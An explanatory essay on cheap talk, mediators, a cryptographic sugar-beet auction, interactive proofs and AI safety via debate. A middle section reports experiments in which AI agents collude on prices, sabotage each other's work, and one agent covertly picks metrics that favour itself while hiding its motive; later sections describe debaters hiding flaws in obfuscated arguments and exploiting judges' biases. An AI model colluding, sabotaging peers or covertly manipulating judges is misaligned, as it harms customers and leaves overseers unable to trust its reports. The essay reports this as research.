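At a bias of 0.2 the adviser still has two messages, "low" and "high", but the cutoff between them has fallen to 0.1. He says "high" nine times out of ten, so the president learns little from it. At a bias of 0.25 she learns nothing from asking him.

The adviser suffers too. With a bias of 0.1 and two words to choose from, his average loss is about 0.041. If the president could rely on his exact figures, his loss would fall to 0.01, because it would come only from the 0.1 difference in taste and not from imprecision. He would therefore be better off if he were unable to lie, which gives him a selfish reason to look for evidence that she can check, such as documents that he can withhold but not forge.

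Two words are the best case, and there is always a worse "babbling" equilibrium, in which the president treats everything the adviser says as noise. The adviser then has no reason to choose his words carefully, so she is right to ignore him. Crawford and Sobel argued that the two would more naturally settle on the most informative arrangement, since both prefer it before the adviser learns *t*.

### Advice from a salesman, and second opinions

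An adviser may care about only one thing and still be informative about another. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller knows how much the customer would like each good, and wants only to make a sale. Asking whether the goods are worth buying would be pointless, but the customer can ask which one is better, because the seller has no reason to lie about that. In this example, where all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the answer raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds, and both sides gain.

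Wolitzky doubts that this kind of credibility would survive small changes in the seller's preferences. If one good paid a slightly higher commission, for example, the seller would recommend it every time.

A second adviser can do more. Suppose both advisers know *t*, and the president follows their advice when they agree but does something both would hate when they disagree. Then neither can gain by lying alone, even if both are heavily biased. But the president must have such a punishment available and be willing to use it, and it won't stop the advisers from agreeing on the same lie.

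### Aumann's objection to promises

Cheap talk can also be about what the speaker will do. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare. Aumann (1990) used a version in which each hunter's payoffs are:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 8 | 7 |

Both hunters do best if they both hunt stag, but each needs to be more than seven-eighths sure of her partner before hunting stag is worth the risk. They could promise each other to hunt stag, but Aumann objected that a hunter who plans to hunt hare would make the same promise, because her payoff rises from 7 to 8 if her partner hunts stag. The promise therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do".

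The objection depends on the payoffs. In the hunting game El Mir and colleagues gave their AI agents, hunting hare always gave a payoff of 3, so an agent that planned to hunt hare had nothing to gain from a false promise.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought the argument was strong but suspected that talk would work anyway. A hunter who expects her partner to believe her does best to keep her word, since stag then gives her 9 and hare gives her 8. Farrell thought the order of events might matter. Aumann's argument is compelling if she has already chosen hare when she speaks, but it is much less clear if she speaks before choosing.

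Charness (2000) tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* on students in Barcelona, using payoffs like Aumann's. In each of ten rounds, one member of each anonymous pair wrote down which option she intended to play, and then both chose. Senders promised the equivalent of stag 95% of the time, and after that promise both players chose it in 282 of 315 cases. Without messages, both chose it in 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the payoffs. When Charness made senders choose their action before writing the message, the results were erratic and closer to what Aumann predicted, as Farrell had suggested.

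Charness concluded that the data clearly refute the purely logical argument that a self-serving message cannot be credible. But an experiment by Clark and colleagues, which he also describes, gave Aumann's argument more support. Both players sent messages at once, and they promised stag 81% of the time but played it only 42% of the time, against 19% without messages. Even when both had promised, they kept their word only half the time, compared with 96% in a game where the safe choice pays the same whatever the partner does. The risk of trusting in the first game was no greater than in Charness's hardest version, because both required a hunter to be seven-eighths sure that the partner would play stag. One written promise may be more convincing than two simultaneous ones. Promises raised cooperation in both experiments, so they carried some information, but the difference between 50% and 96%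 suggests that people notice when a liar would have said the same thing.

Talk was much less effective in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Charness's students promised to cooperate 79% of the time, and kept the promise about one time in ten. Their partners didn't believe them and cooperated just as rarely. This result is bleaker than usual, since two reviews that pooled many such experiments, by David Sally (1995) and Daniel Balliet (2010), found that communication raises cooperation in dilemmas of this kind. Balliet also found that face-to-face discussion helps more than written messages, and Charness's students had only one line on a slip of paper from a stranger they could not identify.

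Where promises are weak, a record of past actions may help more. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared cheap talk with letting players see each other's previous move in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. Talk worked better than observation when the payoffs gave the speaker reason to be truthful, and worse when they did not.

### AI agents that talk to each other

AI agents now play similar games. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with agents built on Claude, the company's family of language models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which ruined their total reward. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, good or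 bad. Agents built on different models, or with different histories, would probably vary more.

In another game, three to eight agents with identical costs sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In such a market, sellers normally undercut each other until little profit is left. Given a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. No agent could enforce the agreement, but each could see its rivals' prices and respond in the next round, which a player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma can't do.

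When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Rivals can read the prices that a seller posts for customers. In 2026 incidents, AI agents also pooled information on message boards they had improvised.

Some of the Claude agents behaved much like the biased adviser. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They sabotaged each other's work, but agents built on Mythos 5, one of the newer models, ended 98% of runs with a truce. In several runs, they agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest. The agent assigned Rust privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to pick them for that reason.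 The losers could check the contest's results, and they conceded, but an agent with an interest in the outcome had chosen what to measure.

Anthropic also tested whether agents notice an unreliable adviser. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might lie. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, agents built on Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%.

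### When honest agents follow the crowd

Agents can fail to share what they know even when they have a common goal and none of them lies. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups built on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. As in human groups, agents kept their private facts to themselves or dropped them once the others seemed to agree.

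Conformity also makes a group easy to capture. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* reports that the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology closely matches how networks of language-model agents change their opinions. In this model, each agent's next belief is a weighted average of its original belief, its current belief and its neighbours' current beliefs.

Suppose, for example, that five honest agents start out certain that an answer is wrong, and a sixth never stops insisting that it is right. Each honest agent gives a weight *g* to its original belief and none to its current belief, and divides the rest equally among the other five agents. The honest agents' belief in the wrong answer then settles at (1 − *g*)/(1 + 4*g*).

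If *g* is zero, this is 100%, because agents that only average what they hear end up fully converted by the one that won't budge. Adding more honest agents only delays this. If *g* is 10%, they settle at 64%, and if it is 50%, at 17%. A higher *g* protects them, but it also makes them slower to accept a correction from a neighbour who is right. With *g* at 10%, having twenty honest agents instead of five would lower the figure to 31%. The five could get the same result by cutting the weight they give the stubborn agent from 18% to 4.5% and giving the difference to one another, provided they could tell which agent it was.

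## An auction without a trusted auctioneer

People who cannot rely on each other's word can sometimes use a mediator, whom they all trust to collect private information and give each of them a recommendation or a result. A mediator also acts only by sending messages, and nobody has to follow its recommendations, but it can help the participants reach outcomes they could not reach alone. Economists and cryptographers have worked out when the participants can do the mediator's job themselves. In January 2008, the Danish sugar-beet industry used the cryptographers' methods to run an auction without a trusted auctioneer.

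### What a mediator adds

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each chooses whether to dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Ben swerves | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to dare only if the other swerves. They could toss a coin in public to decide who dares, which would give each of them 4.5 on average. Or each could independently swerve with probability 2/3, which is also an equilibrium and gives each about 4.67 on average.

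A mediator can do better with three cards, which read "both swerve", "only Ann dares" and "only Ben dares". It draws one at random and privately tells each driver only what that driver should do. If it tells Ann to dare, she knows Ben was told to swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If it tells her to swerve, Ben is equally likely to swerve or dare, so she gets an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying. She obeys either way, and so does Ben. Each gets 5 on average. If the mediator draws "both swerve" half the time and each of the other cards a quarter of the time, the average rises to 5.25.

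Aumann introduced this kind of arrangement in 1974 and called it a correlated equilibrium. It depends on secrecy, because if Ann knew that the card read "both swerve", she would dare and get 7 instead of 6. Anything that replaces the mediator must draw the card in a way that nobody can rig, and tell each driver only their own instruction.

### Replacing the mediator with talk

Ann and Ben cannot do this by plain talk, because both know every message that passes between them. In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proposed a cryptographic protocol that replaces the mediator for two players with limited computing power. But Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen prove in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games every such protocol relies on empty threats, punishments that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

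Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that plain talk is enough when there are four or more players. Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024) describe a version of his method in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*. The players list the possible outcomes, repeating each in proportion to its probability. Player 1 secretly chooses a way to shuffle the list and tells Player 3. Player 2 secretly picks a position in the list and tells Player 4. The shuffle and the position together determine the outcome, so neither Player 1 nor Player 2 can rig it, and nobody knows both. The players then exchange disguised pieces of this information until each can work out his own instruction but nobody else's. After the opening choices, two players send each message, so if one of them lies, the two versions won't match.

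*Universal Mechanisms* (Forges, 1990) extended the result to games in which the players start with private information. It uses the same conversation scheme for every game with at least four players. Laclau and colleagues address what happens after a player cheats. Their players run eleven versions of the conversation at once, including four in which one player stays silent. If the others identify a cheater, they can use the version in which that player was silent.

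These results allow for only one cheat at a time. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) allows up to *k* players to collude for their own benefit, and up to *t* others to behave unpredictably because they are malicious, are faulty or want something nobody expected. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) works out how many players it takes to replace any mediator. The last column applies their rules to two colluders and one unpredictable player.

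| What the players have | Players needed | If *k* = 2 and *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels | more than 3*k* + 3*t* | 10 |
| Private channels, known payoffs and a punishment for cheats | more than 2*k* + 3*t* | 8 |
| Private channels and cryptography | more than *k* + 3*t* | 6 |
| Private channels, cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | more than *k* + *t* | 4 |

The first row has the same two-thirds requirement as the generals with unsigned messages, if colluders and unpredictable players both count as traitors. In the last two rows, a cheat may still gain a little, but the players can make that gain as small as they like. With fewer players than a row requires, replacement fails in at least one game, though it may work in others.

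Abraham and colleagues concede that these methods still require trust, though not in a mediator. The players must trust that nobody can intercept their private channels and, in the last row, that the directory gives the right key for each player. Abraham and colleagues suggest that people may find the channels and directory easier to trust than a mediator.

### The farmers and their only buyer

Denmark's several thousand sugar beet farmers all sold to one company, Danisco. Each farmer's contract gave both the right and the obligation to deliver a certain quantity. When the European Union drastically cut its support for sugar beets, the industry needed to move these contracts to the farms where growing beets was most profitable. Farmers had rarely traded contracts until then, and had mostly done so in private deals, so Danisco and the growers' association, DKS, wanted a national auction.

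They chose a double auction, which has many buyers and many sellers. Each farmer states how much he would buy or sell at every possible price. For example, a buyer might want 300 tons at any price up to 400 kroner, but only 100 tons at prices above 400 and up to 700. The auctioneer adds up supply and demand at each price and finds the price at which they match. All trades then take place at that price.

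The auctioneer in such a sale normally sees every bid. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain why the farmers would have been reluctant to give Danisco that role. A bid reveals how productive a farm is and how well its owner is doing, and Danisco was renegotiating prices with the same farmers. A farmer who feared that Danisco might misuse the bids could bid differently and distort the result, even if Danisco never misused them.

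DKS could not run the auction alone either, because Danisco administered the contracts, and some contracts served as security for debts that farmers owed Danisco. Hiring a consultancy to run it would have been expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on who could see the data and who would be liable for a leak.

Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the research project that built the system, split the auctioneer's job among themselves. Each ran one server. A program on each farmer's computer divided his bid into three encrypted parts, one for each server. After the deadline, a representative of each organization inserted a USB stick with its secret keys and typed a password, and three ordinary laptops computed the price together.

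The auction had 1,229 bidders and 4,000 possible prices, so the laptops had to process about 9 million numbers. This took about thirty minutes on 14 January 2008, according to *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* in ERCIM News. Bidders traded rights to produce about 25,000 tons of beets. Bogetoft and colleagues believe the auction was the first large practical use of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from private inputs without revealing those inputs to each other.

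### Adding bids that nobody can read

The method relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces called shares. It takes two points to determine a straight line. The farmer's computer therefore chooses a line with a random slope whose height at *x* = 0 is his bid, and gives each server the line's height at a different nonzero *x*.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which works like a clock numbered 0 to 10, so 11 counts as 0 and 14 as 3. At some price, one farmer wants to buy 5 tons and another wants 4. The first farmer's computer picks a slope of 3 and the second's picks 2.

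| | Server 1 (*x* = 1) | Server 2 (*x* = 2) | Server 3 (*x* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid of 5, hidden by 5 + 3*x* | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Bid of 4, hidden by 4 + 2*x* | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum of the two shares | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Server 1 cannot infer anything about the first farmer's bid from the 8 he sent. For every bid from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would have produced an 8, and all the slopes were equally likely.

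Each server now adds its own two shares and announces the sum. The announced numbers lie on a new line, whose height at *x* = 0 is the total of the two bids. The line rises by 5 from Server 1 to Server 2, so its height at *x* = 0 is 3 − 5 = −2, which is 9 on this clock. The servers have found the total demand, 5 + 4 = 9, although none of them has seen either bid. If there were only two farmers, each could subtract his own bid from the total and learn the other's, but with more than a thousand, the total reveals very little about any one bid.

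In the real auction, the servers used a 65-bit prime instead of 11. They did not need to reveal the totals, only whether demand exceeded supply at a given price. This comparison takes multiplication as well as addition. Each server can multiply two of its shares, but the product of two straight lines is a curve that takes three points to determine, so the auction needed at least three servers. The servers split their products into new shares and combine these to get back to a straight line.

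To compare demand with supply, the servers took the difference and disguised it by adding a large random number that was not available to any of them. They revealed the sum, then used shares of the random number's binary digits to work out whether demand or supply was larger. They started with the middle price and halved the remaining range after each comparison, so about 12 comparisons were enough for all 4,000 prices. The results of these comparisons revealed nothing beyond the final price, since demand was higher than supply at every price below it and lower at every price above it.

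A simpler system could have removed the farmers' names and let one party read the bids. Bogetoft and colleagues rejected this because the bids would still have shown how much farmers wanted to trade at every price besides the one the auction set. That information is valuable to a market's only buyer.

### People who would rather keep the answer to themselves

The three bodies all wanted the auction to work. In other cases, each party may want to learn the answer and keep it from the rest. If everyone must contribute a share at the end, a selfish player can wait for the others' shares and withhold his own.

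Abraham and colleagues prevent this by adding fake rounds. In each round, the shares contain the real answer with a certain probability, and otherwise they contain a zero that everyone will recognize as fake. Nobody can tell which until the players combine their shares. If the result is fake, they go on to another round, but if anyone withholds a share, they all stop.

Suppose learning the answer alone is worth 10 to a player, having everyone learn it is worth 5, and he gets 0 if nobody does. If half the rounds are real, withholding a share gives him 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5, so he gains nothing by cheating. The more players value being the only one to know, the rarer the real rounds must be, so the designer needs to know roughly how much they value it. If fewer than a third of the players may collude, the designer doesn't need to know this, because the others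 have enough shares to recover the answer anyway.

### What the farmers still had to trust

The bodies running any two of the three servers could have pooled their data and read every bid, and the farmers would have had no way to find out. The system was still safer than a single auctioneer. If each body had a 5% chance of being willing to share its data improperly, a single auctioneer would put the bids at risk 5% of the time. At least two of the three bodies would be willing only about 0.7% of the time, if their decisions were independent. Danisco and DKS also had opposing interests, which made a secret deal between them less likely.

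Bogetoft and colleagues assumed that the servers would follow the agreed procedure, and they say that none of the three bodies seriously suspected the others of planning an attack. The bodies wanted to be able to "choose not to know" the bids, so that none of them would be responsible for keeping the bids secret, which is a more modest aim than protection against a determined cheat.

One project wrote the software for all three servers, so they shared any risk it carried. The farmers also encrypted their bids with a program they downloaded from the auction's own website, and a faulty or dishonest version could have exposed the bids before they were split into shares. Even a 1% chance of this would have been a bigger danger than the 0.7% chance of collusion in the example. Most farmers, according to Bogetoft and colleagues, would not have known what multiparty computation was. About 80% of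 survey respondents said that confidentiality mattered to them and that they were happy with what the system offered, which shows that they trusted the system but not that they had checked it.

The farmers also got no evidence that the price was right. A farmer could check that he was buying or selling the amount he had offered to trade at that price, but not that supply matched demand at that price, because he could not see the other bids and the servers did not supply a proof.

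Sealed hardware would still have required trust. Bogetoft and colleagues point out that somebody must install, update and back up a box that can read every bid, and the two sides would have had to agree on who would do this. The same problem arises if the box contains an AI model acting as mediator.

Finally, nothing in the system showed that a bid reflected a farmer's true costs. A farmer who would have paid 500 kroner could bid as if 450 were his limit, and the servers would process the false figure just as they would a true one. The reason to believe the bids was that farmers had little to gain from lying. With 1,229 bidders, one bid would rarely move the price, and a farmer who bid falsely might miss a trade he wanted.

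Even an ideal mediator faces this problem. Abraham and colleagues give an example from Shoham and Tennenholtz in which each player holds a 0 or a 1, and a mediator announces whether the sum is odd or even. A player who lies about his number makes the announcement wrong for everyone else, but he can reverse it and learn the truth.

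## A weak checker and a strong prover

The Danish farmers could not have checked their auction's price without repeating the whole calculation. In the 1980s, computer scientists discovered that checking a result can take far less computation than producing it. A party with little computing power can question a much stronger one it does not trust and become almost certain that the stronger party's claim is true.

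Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced these exchanges in 1985 and called them interactive proofs. The verifier tosses coins to decide what to ask, and then accepts or rejects the claim. An interactive proof needs two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the procedure convinces the verifier, always or almost always.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a small probability, which is the soundness error.

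Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including one that has unlimited computing power and knows the procedure perfectly.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. Six dots in a ring and six dots in two separate triangles both have six lines, with two at every dot, but they are not isomorphic. This is easy to see with six dots, but nobody knows a fast method that always works for deciding whether two large graphs are isomorphic.

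A prover can show that two large graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. Showing that they are not is harder, because the prover would have to rule out every possible relabelling. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a way around this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover answers which graph it came from.
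3. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise it starts again with a new coin toss.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, so a strong enough prover is always right. If they are isomorphic, shuffled copies of the two look exactly alike, and no amount of computing power can reveal which graph the verifier started from. The prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

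The verifier's hardest task is shuffling labels, and it never learns how the prover tells the graphs apart. But it does rely on its own coin tosses, because a prover that could see or predict them would pass every round.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol does the same for arithmetic. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) credits it to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Like the secret sharing in the sugar-beet auction, the protocol uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which is 101 in this example.

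Take the polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + 2*x* + *xy*. The prover claims that its values add up to 17 when *x* and *y* each run over 0 and 1. The claim is true, since the four values are 3, 3, 5 and 6.

The prover first sums *g* over *y* only, leaving *x* as a variable, and sends the verifier the result, *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = (3 + 2*x*) + (3 + 3*x*) = 6 + 5*x*. The verifier checks that the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 17, then picks a random number from 0 to 100 as a challenge. If it picks 10, the line's value is 56, and the prover now has to justify the smaller claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 56. It sends *g*(10, *y*), which is 23 + 10*y*. The verifier checks this line the same way and picks another challenge, 7, which gives 93. Finally, the verifier computes *g*(10, 7) for itself.

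The table compares this with what happens if the prover claims that the sum is 18.

| Step | Claim of 17 | Claim of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's first line | 6 + 5*x* | 6 + 6*x* |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 11 = 17 | 6 + 12 = 18 |
| Its value at the challenge, 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Prover's second line | 23 + 10*y* | 23 + 20*y* |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 23 + 33 = 56 | 23 + 43 = 66 |
| Its value at the challenge, 7 | 93 | 163, which is 62 modulo 101 |
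| Verifier's own value of *g*(10, 7) | 93, so it accepts | 93, so it rejects |

The lying prover cannot send the true line, 6 + 5*x*, because its values add up to 17, so it has to send a different one. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and 6 + 6*x* and 6 + 5*x* meet at 0. If the first challenge had been 0, both lines would have given 6, and the prover could have told the truth from then on and passed. The chance of this is 1 in 101. The second challenge gives the prover one more chance of the same size, so the soundness error is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

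*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the general bound on the soundness error. The tighter form of the bound is the number of variables times the highest power of any one variable, divided by the prime. Running the example four times independently brings the error below one in a million, as does running it once with a prime above two million.

The verifier must reject any polynomial of too high a degree, as *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) explains. Here, that means anything but a straight line. A curve with enough bends could have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 18 and still agree with the true line at almost every challenge. The verifier must also keep each challenge secret until it has the prover's line. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 10 could send 65 + 90*x*. Modulo 101, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 18,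 and its value at 10 is 56, the same as the true line's.

With four terms, the verifier saves no work. With 40 variables, there would be more than a trillion terms, but the verifier would send only 40 challenges and compute *g* once.

### How much an interactive proof can cover

In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that IP = PSPACE, meaning that two classes of questions are the same. IP is the class of questions that a fast verifier can settle by an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

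One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof might have to give a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent could make, which could fill more pages than anyone could read. Shamir's theorem means that a prover that knows the answer can convince a fast verifier in a conversation of reasonable length. The theorem doesn't limit the prover's work, which may include searching the whole game. Cryptographers have since built on sum-check to make proofs practical for smaller calculations, including those of some AI models.

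### Proving a claim without revealing why it is true

The test for whether two graphs differ can leak information. A dishonest verifier could send the prover a third graph, found somewhere else, and learn which of the two it matches. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

Suppose a prover knows a relabelling that turns graph A into graph B. It wants to prove that the graphs are isomorphic without revealing the relabelling. In each round, it randomly relabels A and sends the resulting graph, C. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for either the relabelling that turns A into C or the one that turns B into C. A prover that knows the secret can always answer. If A and B were not isomorphic, C could match at most one of them, so the prover would fail at least half the time. A false claim again has less than one chance in a million of passing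 twenty rounds.

The verifier learns nothing else because it could have written the record by itself. It could toss the coin first to pick a graph, shuffle that graph, and write down C, the question and the answer as if they had come in the usual order. This record would look just like a real one, so a record of the rounds convinces nobody else. The verifier is convinced only because it received C before it chose its question.

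Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson used commitments to extend this to every claim that has a short, easily checked proof. If the sugar-beet farmers had published commitments to their bids, the three servers could in principle have proved that supply matched demand at the announced price, without revealing any bid.

### Debate between two AI models

All of these proofs need a claim that can be stated mathematically, but people also want to know whether a summary is fair or a plan is safe. Developers train AI models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, and this works badly when people cannot tell which answers are good.

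*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two AI models to argue in front of a human judge. Both models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one said the most useful true things. One model wins only if the other loses. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can check both.

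The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The judge asks for the count in each half of the range, and she answers four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob says the count for the upper half is false. Alice splits that half into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the upper count. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

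For numbers up to about a trillion, this takes 40 splits. The judge only adds small sets of numbers and checks whether one number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, debate before a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class that Shamir's theorem covers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript. Debate relies on the opponent to find the lie, while sum-check uses random challenges to expose it.

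### Knowing that an argument is wrong, but not where

Bob may be unable to find the lie. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a huge number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test tells Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But to find out which one, he would have to factor the number, and nobody has a fast way to do that. He has to guess, and if he challenges a true claim, he loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

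Sum-check avoids this problem because of its algebra. A long argument in words may be wrong in only one place, but two different lines disagree almost everywhere, so a random challenge almost always picks a point where they differ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice still divides her claim into smaller claims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She divides that claim, and they repeat this until they reach a question small enough for a human to judge. If Alice named the right direction, she earns points according to how far off Bob was.

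Suppose Alice makes ten claims about ranges, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which one. Bob states that exactly one is false, which implies that Alice's main claim is false, and he gives each of the ten a 90% chance of being true. To beat him, Alice must find an estimate that is badly wrong. She can't, because the claim she picks is probably true, and his estimate is then off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his estimate is off by about one point.

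If Alice is honest and knows that her smaller claims are true, she can win by picking any that Bob has rated too low. But her argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument that depends on ten claims all being true is fragile, since a 5% doubt about each could mean a 50% doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, the claim still holds even if a sixth of all the studies turn out badly flawed. Their rules reject even correct fragile arguments, because nobody can tell them from obfuscated ones.

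The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. It also requires Bob to do more computing than Alice. The bound on his work includes a factor of about a billion if she makes ten claims at a time, and 64 if she makes two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 because the first version defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong.

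### When the judge is a person or a model

The theorem about prover-estimator debate treats human judgment as an oracle that always answers the last small question correctly. Similarly, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory of interactive proofs models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly. People and language models don't check that reliably, so when they act as verifiers, researchers can't calculate the soundness error and can only measure how often the provers they tried fooled the judges they tried.

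Repetition also helps much less. Twenty rounds of the graph test work because each coin toss is independent, whereas an argument that fools a judge once will probably fool it again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, judge the same items several times and took a majority vote. A single vote was right 46.3% of the time, and the majority of five votes was right 48.2%. The study attributes the small gain to errors that the votes share.

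Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. Irving and colleagues had two programs compete to convince a judge that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later studies found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but much less when the judge had the same information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

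### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. In the main experiment, each then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much better-informed model, and chose again. About half had started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, true or false, accuracy did not improve.

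This result supports debate less than the rise of 16 points suggests. Participants started below 50%, so choosing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. And if a judge is right 57.6% of the time, a verdict in favour of a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by only 57.6 ÷ 42.4, or about 1.4. If the claim had a 10% chance of being true, the verdict raises that chance to 13%. In the earlier example with mostly honest senders, a bare assertion raised that chance to 36%.

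Combining several people's weighted votes gave the best result, 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. But accuracy on those rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, and their test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the data provide no real evidence of this.

Rhetoric also affects human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had altered one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or by repeating early information to anchor the reader. The altered side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. It gained 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to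 14.2), but none of the four techniques had a significant effect when tested alone. The researchers had kept only altered debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical rhetoric may have less effect on people.

### AI judges

AI models are cheaper judges than humans, and developers already use them to reward other models during training. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

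*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates what makes the difference. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers could check every solution automatically, so they knew when the judge was wrong. They compared these debates with a version in which the proposer argued alone.

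Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Debate had no effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. A judge that repeats an objection without checking it is trusting the critic's opinion rather than relying on evidence.

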